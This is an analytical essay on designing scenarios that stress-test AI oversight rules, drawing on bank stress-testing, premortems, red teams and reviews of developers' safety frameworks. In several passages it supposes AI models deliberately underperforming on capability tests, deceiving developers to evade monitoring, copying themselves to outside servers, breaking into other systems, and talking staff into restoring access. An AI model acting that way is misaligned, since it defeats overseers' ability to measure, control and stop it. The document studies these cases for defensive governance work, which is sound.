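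To guard against complacency, the procedure requires unemployment in the severe scenario to peak at 10% or more, even when the economy is booming, according to Barr. But unemployment also peaked at about 10% after the 2008 crisis, and the scenario published in February 2020 went no higher. Ordinary recessions build up over several quarters, but in spring 2020 governments closed much of the economy within weeks, which had no post-war precedent.

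The Federal Reserve responded quickly, publishing results in June 2020 for three further recessions in which unemployment peaked at between 15.6% and 19.5%. It also capped dividends and stopped large banks from buying back their shares. The banks came through, but this is weaker evidence that the test worked than it might seem, because emergency payments to households and businesses helped many borrowers keep up with their loans. The original scenario understated unemployment, but loan losses were also lower than such high unemployment would usually cause.

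The 2022 scenario had a more basic fault, because its interest rates moved in the wrong direction. Inflation was already high when the Federal Reserve published it, but the severe scenario assumed that a recession would push inflation down to 1.4% by early 2023 and that the three-month Treasury rate would stay close to zero. The milder baseline put that rate at 0.9%, which was also far off. All 34 banks in the test passed.

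Hrung and Rothenberg calculate that since 1948 the correlation between changes in unemployment and changes in the three-month rate has been −0.10, or −0.20 without the years after 2008. They conclude that a plausible scenario of rising unemployment is unlikely to include a sharp rise in rates. But a correlation so close to zero is a poor reason to rule out that combination. The obstacle was that designers started from unemployment and made every other variable fit a recession, which left out the case of a bank getting into trouble while jobs were plentiful. Hrung and Rothenberg suggest sometimes starting from inflation or interest rates instead. They work for the American Bankers Association, whose members take these tests, but their proposal would make the tests harder for those members to predict.

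The rise in interest rates cut the value of the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank had bought when rates were low. When depositors began to leave, the bank did not have the cash to pay them, and it failed in March 2023. It had never taken the stress test. A 2018 law had raised the asset threshold for testing from $50 billion to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's average assets reached that threshold only at the end of 2021, and a bank that crosses it has two to three years to prepare, according to Tully. A better scenario would therefore have made no difference to this bank unless the rule about which banks take the test had also changed.

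Even both changes together might not have been enough. *Stress Testing* (Feldberg, 2024), a statement to Congress, cites an analysis by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. Covas found that in a stress test with higher interest rates, Silicon Valley Bank's interest income would have risen and offset some of the loss on its assets, so the bank might not have had to hold more capital. Feldberg suspects the analysis is partly self-interested but thinks Covas has a point.

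A much simpler check would have caught the problem. Under an international standard that American regulators never adopted, supervisors look for banks whose economic value would fall by more than 15% of their core capital after a sudden change in interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank reported in its annual filings that a rise of two percentage points would cut its economic value by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. The comparison is rough because these percentages are shares of the bank's economic value, not its core capital. Even so, Feldberg has no doubt that the bank would have breached the standard.

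### Borrowing a disaster from the past

Five misses could be bad luck, or a selection of the worst cases. In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann looked for a pattern in 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each crisis, they built a simple model that predicted economic growth from its own past, using only data from before the crisis. They used the model's worst error up to that point as the stress scenario and applied it a year before the crisis began. They compared the scenario's fall in growth with the actual fall.

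The scenario was milder than reality in 67% of the crises, including all 11 that began in 2007 or 2008. It was severe enough in 64% of cases that followed three years of weak growth, but in only 17% of those that followed strong growth. A designer who looks to recent history for a worst case will therefore tend to choose the mildest scenarios in good times, when people are also least willing to consider harsher ones.

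The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenarios because the fall in growth during a crisis includes the damage that failing banks do to the economy, which a simple model cannot capture. But most of the models that supervisors used at the time could not capture it either.

The study also casts doubt on starting scenarios from the economy at all. Only a little over half of the crises followed a period of weak or unstable growth. In the others, the banks got into trouble first and the economy followed. A supervisor who always begins with a recession, however deep, will miss those cases for much the same reason that the 2022 scenario missed the rise in interest rates.

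Each of these errors is more serious when a test uses only one scenario. If designers had based one scenario on the last crisis and another on rising rates, the test might have anticipated what happened in 2023 even though the first scenario did not. Feldberg and several colleagues at the Treasury's research office had recommended using multiple scenarios about a decade before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

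### Nobody gained from a harsh test

Banks also run their own stress tests, which were mild too before the crisis. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by a senior Bank of England official, gives three explanations. One is disaster myopia, the tendency to treat a danger as less likely the longer ago it last happened. British rules required banks to consider a once-in-25-years downturn. Based on the 25 years before 2007, that meant the economy shrinking by 1.4%, but such downturns had averaged 3.8% since 1857.

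Haldane's second explanation is that a bank cannot see the whole network of firms it is exposed to. It may know its own borrowers but not who else has lent to them, or which other firms would fail if those borrowers failed.

The third is incentives, which Haldane illustrates with a story. A few years before the crisis, British officials asked a group of banks why the shocks in their internal tests were so modest. One banker's reply left the others staring at their shoes. Nobody, the banker said, had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management, because if such a shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

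This is one anecdote, told by an official with some interest in blaming the banks, though Haldane says the authorities were just as prone to disaster myopia. It fits another of Haldane's observations. When officials later asked banks to work through a severe recession much like the one then under way, some replied that a new test would take months. A bank that needs months to run a test cannot be using it to make decisions. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks.

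### The case for the tests

According to Barr, large American banks have raised their main capital ratio from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the crisis, and have become much better at measuring their own risks. Stress tests deserve only part of the credit, because other new rules also pushed capital up. The older measures that the tests supplemented gave no better warning. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) notes that neither of the two main capital ratios in use before the crisis indicated trouble in 2007.

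In *Supervisors as information producers*, Petrella and Resti (2013) found that share prices responded to the results of the 2011 European stress test, which investors could not fully predict. A test can therefore give a bank like Dexia the wrong grade and still provide useful information about other banks.

Supervisors have also widened the range of scenarios. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank began exploratory tests, which examine unusual dangers without setting capital requirements. The European Central Bank's 2024 test simulated a cyberattack. The Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios, including one with high inflation in a weak economy and others in which large financial firms other than banks fail.

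The best argument for the tests is that capital can absorb almost any kind of loss. A bank that raises $5 billion because of a hypothetical housing crash can use it to cover losses from a pandemic. Supervisors can therefore choose the wrong scenario and still make the bank safer, provided the scenario is severe enough to make it raise capital. The argument does not extend to cases like Dexia's, because capital is a poor defence against a sudden shortage of cash.

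### What carries over to AI

AI oversight rules have little that works like bank capital, which can absorb losses whatever their cause. If a developer adds a clause about stolen model weights after an exercise, the clause will not help when a model damages outside systems during a training run. A few repairs are more general, such as giving the engineer on duty authority to stop any model immediately. But choosing the wrong scenario is generally a worse mistake in AI than in banking, because the resulting repair may be useless in every other scenario.

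In Judge's account of 2009, supervisors could run a harsh test because they had a remedy ready. That lesson does apply to AI developers. If a developer tests its safety framework a week before a major release, with no time to change it, its testers will know that a serious finding can only cause trouble.

AI scenarios can also repeat the design errors of bank stress tests. OpenAI's trouble with an unreleased model that got into outside systems is an obvious basis for a scenario, but if every developer now tests for a repeat of it, they will all be focusing on the last crisis. A scenario writer who starts with a capability threshold and makes everything else consistent with it is doing what the Federal Reserve did with unemployment. The politically awkward case might be one in which a developer's own chief executive, or its government, wants a dangerous model to keep running.

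AI has no loss model. In 2009 supervisors could estimate that banks would lose 18% to 20% of their credit-card lending over two years in the worse scenario, because they had long records of how borrowers behave in recessions. Nobody has comparable equations for estimating how many power cuts to expect from an AI model's skill at breaking into networks. Testers of AI rules therefore can't add up the damage and compare it with a pass mark. They have to follow the case from trigger to report and judge whether each step happens. Time, in hours, is the one quantity they can often estimate. This method is cruder, but it avoids the danger of relying on an outdated loss model, like the one that wrongly made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac look safe for six years.

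AI also lacks a long record. Even with 43 crises to study, Alfaro and Drehmann found that scenarios drawn from history were too mild in most of them. Designers with only a few years of AI incidents will be tempted to rely on analogies, and Borio and colleagues show how badly these can fail. They recreated a common method from before the crisis, in which banks treated new securities backed by pools of loans as if they were company bonds with the same credit rating. They then applied the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, which dated from the Great Depression, and cut the price of the remaining securities by three times the worst annual fall since 1990. For every rating except the highest, the real losses were still worse. A tester who uses an ordinary computer worm as the model for a self-copying AI agent could make the same mistake. Making the worm spread faster would not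 correct it if the agent can also talk an employee into restoring its access.

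## Turning the rules into claims that a case could break

To follow a case from trigger to report, a tester has to know what each step depends on, and rules rarely state this. For example, the clause "the safety committee reviews test results before any release" protects people only if evaluators ran the right test, got a correct result and passed it on in time, and if the committee can refuse the release. So before inventing any cases, the designer should go through the rules clause by clause and write down what must be true for each one to protect anyone. Each item on that list is a claim, and a useful scenario makes at least one of them false.

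### Assumptions and defeaters

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for the US Army that does this, called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions in an existing plan, including unwritten ones, and identify which are load-bearing and which are vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would need major changes were it false. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false during the life of the plan. Planners then concentrate on the assumptions that are both, looking for early signs of failure and ways to prevent or prepare for it.

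If a company holds its safety meetings in one particular room, its assumption that the room will be available is vulnerable but not load-bearing, because the committee can meet somewhere else. The assumption that the company can switch off its own model is certainly load-bearing, and how vulnerable it is depends on where the model runs. If a cloud company hosts some of the copies, that assumption belongs near the top of the list.

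Safety engineers approach the problem from the other end. They often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. They then look for defeaters, the facts that would undo the argument. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon because it failed a test of the relevant skills. Three different facts could defeat this:

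- Someone builds a weapon with the model's help, so the conclusion is false.
- A software fault spoiled the test, so the evidence is worthless.
- The model deliberately underperformed. The score is genuine but no longer supports the conclusion.

Engineers try to rule out each defeater with further evidence and record those they can't rule out. A scenario designer can use the recorded defeaters as premises. The two methods work well together because assumption-based planning identifies the claims that matter and defeaters supply the facts that would break them.

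Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Collman, Rogero and Brewer expose them in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* by putting missing words back into a company's sentences. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm". The critics changed this to models that "we assess to" pose such risks, which makes it obvious that the safeguards depend on the assessment being right.

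### What counts as an incident

The legal duty to report incidents is a good place to try this, because so much depends on a few definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk coming about. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property.
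- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The New York State Legislature adopted the same four definitions in the RAISE Act. Except for the one about deception, they apply only once harm has occurred. They therefore rest on the assumption that harm will follow quickly and visibly enough for a report to be useful. A model that copies itself to an outside server and does nothing noticeable for a month would break that assumption. If it got out through a badly configured firewall, without deceiving anyone, the developer would have nothing to report.

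The definitions also weaken the most urgent duty in both laws, which is to warn within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A stolen model that is about to hurt people doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone. Unless deception is involved, the 24-hour duty begins only after the first injury or an enormous financial loss. A tester has to go by this wording, even though a court might read the law more broadly and a sensible company would call the police anyway.

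### When the clock starts

California gives the company 15 days to report the incident after "discovering" it, but the Act does not define that word. Discovery could happen when an engineer sees something odd in the logs, or a week later, when the company's lawyers decide that it was an incident. The deadline protects people only if little time passes between those two moments.

The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) addresses part of this problem. The 72 hours can run from a determination that an incident has occurred or from the time the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

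Suppose a developer has those facts at nine on Monday morning, and its committee makes the determination at nine on Friday. The report is due on Thursday if the clock starts when the developer has the facts, and on the following Monday if it starts at the determination. The section does not specify which applies. Thursday seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by postponing its meeting, but a company that has missed Thursday will have a reason to argue for Monday. A new state office could settle the question, since it has the power to make rules under the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

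Even Thursday depends on somebody having recognised the facts as a reportable incident. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the definition of such an incident can take years to settle. The United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Khan's paper is a good model for this exercise. It goes through OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law provision by provision, asking what each would need in order to work. OpenAI wanted a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The proposal therefore assumes that the center always has enough staff, and Khan points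 out that the protection would be weakest when the center was busiest. Khan also finds that the proposal's duty to report incidents involving deployed models assumes the developer can see those incidents. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what happens.

### A threshold for automated research

Thresholds depend on measurement, so their assumptions are more technical. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, and automation must plausibly be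 a substantial cause.

Doubling here means one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81, not 18. The two baselines for comparison are the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and the rate it would otherwise expect.

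For the clause to protect anyone, at least four things must be true:

- Anthropic can measure overall capability on a scale where "double" has a clear meaning.
- It can estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which gets harder as AI does more of the work.
- It can tell the effect of automation from the effect of more staff and more computers.
- Someone makes the judgement while there is still time to act on it.

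The policy's wording addresses some of these difficulties. The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast, and "plausible" is a low standard of proof, so the company need not wait until it is certain. A sustained speed-up just below the threshold is harder to handle. At 1.8 times the old rate, three years would bring 5.4 years' worth of progress without counting as a doubling. The policy acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder consequences, may be sensible.

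### Reviews of the frameworks

Several groups have critically assessed developers' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored from 0% to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the risk criteria, another scored the governance criteria, and two more checked every score for consistency.

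Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would score only 54%.

| What the reviewers looked for | What they found in the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | Nine scored 0%, and none scored above 10% |
| A definition of how much risk is acceptable | All scored below 25% |
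| Measures against loss of control of a model | Median score of 6% |
| Internal audit | Seven scored 0% |
| A procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | Ten scored 50% or more |
| A procedure for escalating an emergency | Five scored 10% or less |

The last two rows are the most useful for choosing scenarios. Most companies describe how they would decide whether to release a model, but many say little about what happens if that decision turns out badly. This fits Mengesha's argument that frameworks plan for prevention inside one company and not for a joint response. In a crisis, the organisations involved would be having the important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others were reasoning. Nuclear regulators have a standard scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to negotiate what words mean during an accident, but AI developers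 and cloud companies have nothing comparable.

Stelling and colleagues also found clauses that depend on what competitors' models can do. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. The implicit claim is that only one model at a time will have that ability. If Meta's model and a rival's could both help with the same attack, neither would uniquely enable it, so Meta's threshold might not apply.

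The patterns across all 12 companies are more reliable than any one company's score. The reviewers used their own judgement to set the weights, and their ranking puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while other rankings place Meta well below. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The reviewers read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

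Collman and colleagues reviewed five company frameworks in 2025, writing as individuals in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that the companies treat a test result as a measure of what a model can do, when it shows only the minimum. Better prompting or further training may bring out more, and a capable model might deliberately hide an ability. None of the frameworks adequately allowed for a test that misses a real danger, and none included a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

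The paper starts from a very pessimistic view, that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and companies have since replaced most of the policy versions it reviewed. The numerical risk estimates it calls for are also harder to produce than it suggests, because an estimate of the risk from dangers nobody has thought of would be little more than a guess. But its point about missed dangers does not depend on its pessimism, and it identifies an assumption that nearly every capability threshold shares.

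They noticed a smaller omission that is just as useful to a scenario writer. An early version of Anthropic's policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford to pause training. A later version dropped that promise but kept the commitment to pause. That commitment depends on the company being able to survive a pause, and a scenario could make that impossible with something as ordinary as a large bill from a cloud provider.

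### The limits of reading

A document review can't establish how well a rule works, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They gave companies credit for having a capability threshold even if it was too high to catch anything, and for promising an audit even if the company might choose a poor auditor. A framework could therefore score well and still be full of gaps. A company could also have better procedures than it publishes, or ignore the ones it does publish. The reviewers note that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation xAI had promised in its framework.

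The written rules also show little about timing and authority. A reader can't tell, for instance, whether staff would obey an order that stopped a product launch. Someone can list the claims by reading the rules, but checking many of them takes an exercise or a drill.

### Why developers leave themselves room

The reviewers complain most often about the discretion that words such as "may" and "as appropriate" give developers. Developers have reasons for using such words. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It also argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

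Mengesha adds that companies also have self-interested reasons to be vague, since ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and fixed triggers limit what managers can do. But Mengesha also warns that getting a trigger wrong does harm, because repeated false alarms damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it. The new laws may make matters worse, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a good reason to promise less.

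The scientific argument is convincing for tests and safeguards, which are changing quickly, but it is a poor excuse for not naming who can stop a release, because that takes no new science. The governance scores support this distinction. The median is 20%, but a company that copied its competitors' best provisions would reach 75%.

Discretionary clauses are also hard to test. Under a clause such as "the company may pause development", the company complies whether it pauses or carries on, so no case can break the clause. To make it testable, the designer has to turn it into a prediction, such as "given this evidence, the chief executive will pause within a day". The company may rightly object that it never promised this, but that means the written rules don't require the pause. Discretion might still prevent harm in a case the drafters never imagined, but the protection would then come from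 the person exercising it.

### Larkfield and its five claims

The remaining steps use a fictional developer, Larkfield, as an example. Larkfield trains frontier models and is large enough that the heaviest duties in the state laws apply to it. Its safety framework includes a short passage on internal use, as California requires, but all of its testing and decision-making takes place just before a public release. The table lists the framework's main rules, the claims they depend on and one possible defeater for each.

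| Larkfield's rule | Claim it depends on | A fact that would break the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators test every new model before public release | 1. Danger begins only with public release | Staff are already using the model, and it breaks into another company's systems |
| If the test finds a dangerous capability, the company adds safeguards | 2. The test detects the capability | The model succeeds with a tool that the evaluators did not give it |
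| The release committee may delay a model | 3. Someone can stop a release | The chair is away, and the deputy thinks only the chief executive can decide |
| Staff tell the legal team about critical safety incidents | 4. Staff will recognise a reportable incident | An engineer records a model's deception as a software fault |
| The security team contains the model after an incident | 5. The response comes before harm spreads | The model copies itself faster than the team can get approval to shut it down |

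Larkfield's framework depends on all five claims, and recent events suggest that a case could easily break the first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists what the company did while Astra was still unreleased and its Critical rating unconfirmed. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Larkfield's framework would have required none of this before release. If claim 1 is false, even a good test would help little, because the harm would come before anyone had run it.

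OpenAI's announcement also suggests a way to fix claim 2. The company acted because it could not rule out the capability, without waiting for its tests to confirm it. A rule written that way still needs a decent test, but it adds protection when the result is inconclusive, which Larkfield's rule does not.

Some of the claims are still too vague for a case to break. "Someone can stop a release" would hold in almost any scenario, since the board of directors could presumably do it eventually. A stricter version is that Larkfield can reach, at any hour, at least one named person who has the authority and technical access to stop a release without anyone else's consent. A case in which no such person answers the phone would break that claim.

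## Generating candidate cases

A designer can infer what would have to go wrong from a claim such as "someone with authority will answer the phone", but not how that could happen or who would be hurt. Several procedures help people fill in those details. Researchers have tested some of them experimentally, but mostly on plans and predictions rather than sets of rules.

### Working back from failure

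A reverse stress test starts with a failure and works back to events that could cause it. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) turned to the idea because firms were choosing shocks they could easily survive. *Banks should improve stress testing, says UK FSA* reported that the regulator told chief executives it was "struck by how mild" some of their scenarios were. The FSA recommended reverse stress tests after the mortgage lender Northern Rock collapsed, according to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*. Firms must still test their business plans to failure under *Reverse stress testing* (2023), guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm.

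For oversight rules, the designer states a harm, asks what must have happened just before it, and repeats the question until the answer is a decision that the rules were meant to govern. Suppose the harm is that a hospital can't open its patient records for three days. Working back might give this chain:

1. The records system went down because a supplier's network failed.
2. The network failed because an AI model changed its settings while doing a job for Larkfield's staff.
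3. The model had access to the network because a Larkfield manager granted it, without a safety test, since the model was for internal use only.

The designer should stop at the manager's decision, because a safety framework ought to govern who may use an untested model and for what. If the chain stopped at the network failure, nobody at Larkfield would have anything to decide. If it continued to the reasons the manager was in a hurry, it would go beyond what the rules cover. At each step, the designer should also look for a second possible cause. Two causes at each of three steps give eight routes to the same harm, and some will end at a different decision.

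*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2026) describes a large-scale use of the method. The European Central Bank (ECB) required each of 110 banks to invent a geopolitical crisis that would cut its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points.

The banks came up with very different crises, which is a good argument for the method. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In *Crisis?*, Pielichata (2026) faulted the exercise for failing to foresee the crisis in the strait, and reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. That criticism is a little harsh, because the ECB had asked each bank for the crisis most relevant to its own business, not the most likely one. The result also suggests asking more than one person. If each writer has a 25% chance of thinking of a particular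 danger, and they work separately and don't all think alike, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 76% with five writers and 94% with ten.

The banks were worse at imagining that their remedies might fail. In their plans, 59% of them would suspend or cut dividends and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Supervisors pointed out that such measures work less well when many banks try them at once. Several banks also projected heavy capital losses with hardly any strain on their cash, even though Dexia had failed in 2011 because it ran short of cash. An AI developer's staff could make a similar mistake by ending a scenario with a call to the cloud company that hosts the model, without considering that other developers with the same problem may be calling too. The ECB did not let banks assume any new government support, and a scenario designer can similarly rule out convenient rescues.

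Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the required loss. According to ECB Banking Supervision, this could mean that a bank was safe or that its model was barely sensitive to adverse conditions. Similarly, a designer who can reach a harm only through a series of very unlikely events has to determine whether the rules are good or whether the designer knows too little about how they work in practice.

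Investment firms had done worse a decade earlier. *CRD IV Pillar 2 Summary and Stress Testing Observations* (2016), by the FCA, the FSA's successor as their British regulator, called the reverse stress test "poorly understood by firms". Many of their stress-testing reports appeared to be written only to satisfy the reporting rule. Firms also often ended their timelines at the point where they would choose to close down, although the test is supposed to describe a situation from which the firm cannot recover. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its scenario ended with the safety committee sensibly pausing the model, because the scenario would then assume the decision it was meant to test.

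Neither regulator compared firms that worked backwards with firms that worked forwards, so their reports are better evidence of how people misuse the method than of how much it helps.

### Premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which a leader tells a team that its plan has failed badly, instead of asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique. Working alone, members write down possible reasons for the failure, including any they would normally leave unsaid out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The team would normally use the list to improve the plan, but a scenario designer can turn each reason into a case.

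Klein cited only one experiment, which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein wrote that imagining the event as certain raised people's ability to identify reasons "correctly" by 30%, but Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the experimenters never assessed the quality of the reasons. A longer list still helps someone who will check every item against the rules, but it takes longer to check.

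Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for swine flu. According to Collins, a premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed completely lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing one in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

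Losing confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues is more useful here because it scored what people found. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming.

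The plan came from a real project, so a panel of senior academics could compare the teams' lists with serious dangers that people had missed at the time. According to Collins, the premortem teams were better at finding these dangers. They also found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. This is close to what a scenario designer needs, but there can't have been more than about 20 teams, and they all worked on the same torpedo plan.

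Premortems also have a side effect that matters a lot for testing rules. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced participants' overconfidence but made them more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Participants who did premortems were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

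These were individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals, and a company may behave differently. Still, a developer's premortem could easily list many hostile governments, skilled thieves and reckless competitors but omit internal problems, such as a slow committee. A simple precaution is to require every reason to include at least one decision by somebody inside the organisation. For example, "thieves stole the model" would become "thieves stole the model, and the security team waited four days to tell anyone".

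Evidence from real projects supports this. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams on year-long projects. The teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons for failure, and one of the main ones was that their games were too complicated. Most teams found solutions, but few simplified their designs. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems from nearly eight years at the Savannah River site and strongly endorsed the technique. Premortems seem to be good at producing cases, but somebody else may have to make sure the cases are acted on.

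Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who had used premortems on national security plans, warned that the results could leak to the press or Congress and that participants could use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That may suit a military strategy, but a scenario set needs a record so that others can later check which cases the group considered and dropped. Recording the cases without naming who suggested them would keep most of the candour and still leave cases to test.

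### Red teams and devil's advocates

A premortem depends on people criticising their own plan, whereas a red team uses other people to attack the plan on its owner's behalf. A red team for AI oversight rules would look for ways a developer could comply with every clause and still cause harm, or ways a dangerous case could fail to reach anyone with the power to stop it.

The case for red teams rests partly on testimony from people who have led them. Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. The team used a premortem in a couple of dozen reviews and, by Miller's account, both it and the sponsors always learned something new. This is encouraging, but outsiders who read a complicated plan carefully will almost always find something new. A better measure is how many serious faults remained after the review.

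An easier option is to appoint a devil's advocate, a group member who has to argue against the plan. But a devil's advocate can do the job adequately by repeating familiar objections, and colleagues can discount them because they know the speaker may not believe them. An engineer who actually thinks the framework will fail has a better reason to keep looking for flaws. Veinott's experiment also suggests that asking people for criticism reduces their confidence less than telling them to assume failure.

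It makes sense to combine the methods by inviting people who already doubt the rules, telling them that a particular harm has happened, and asking them to show that everyone followed the rules. This assignment gives them something definite to look for, as the DAX and MED labels did in Tweney and colleagues' version of Wason's task. Their doubts may be mistaken, but a weak case does little harm at this stage because the designer can still reject it.

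### Incidents and near misses

Cases based on real events are hard to dismiss as fantasy. The designer should work out what kept a past crisis from being worse and write a scenario without that factor, rather than replay the crisis as it happened.

A designer can generate cases by changing one fact at a time in a real incident. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, when people were presumably watching it. The designer could move the event to a weekend, or have it happen while a model was doing routine office work. In another version, the owner of the outside system might notice first and call a customer service number. If the rules work in one version and fail in another, the designer can tell which fact mattered.

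Near misses are useful for the same reason, provided that people do not mistake them for proof of safety, as NASA did with the foam that broke off its shuttles. Official records may contain few near misses, because the state laws mostly require a report only after harm occurs. Designers will have to look inside the company, in engineers' fault reports, customer complaints and the minutes of meetings where somebody decided that a problem was not worth escalating.

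### Scenarios written by machine

AI models can write far more cases than people can. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used AI-written cases to look for faults in OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but OpenAI's was the only detailed spec that was public at the time.

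In one study, researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation". For each of 150,000 random pairs of these values, they had three models write a user's request that brought the two into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.

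Neutral requests were often too easy to answer, so the models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value or the other. This tripled the number of requests. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios. They identified 300,000 of these as varied enough that even the most similar pairs would draw different behaviour.

Twelve models then answered the requests, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. Asking a model to grade the answers directly gave unreliable numbers, so Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, describing seven possible answers from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support for it (6). A model then matched each real answer to a point on the scale.

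The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores, which shows how widely they are spread. Each scenario has two standard deviations, one for each value, and the researchers used the larger:

disagreement = max(standard deviation on value 1, standard deviation on value 2)

The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Twelve models reach that threshold if six score 1 and six score 4. With that much spread, at least two models must differ by three points or more, for example one that is neutral about a value and one that strongly favours it. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

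To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in the spec, three models read the whole spec and judged whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
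| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

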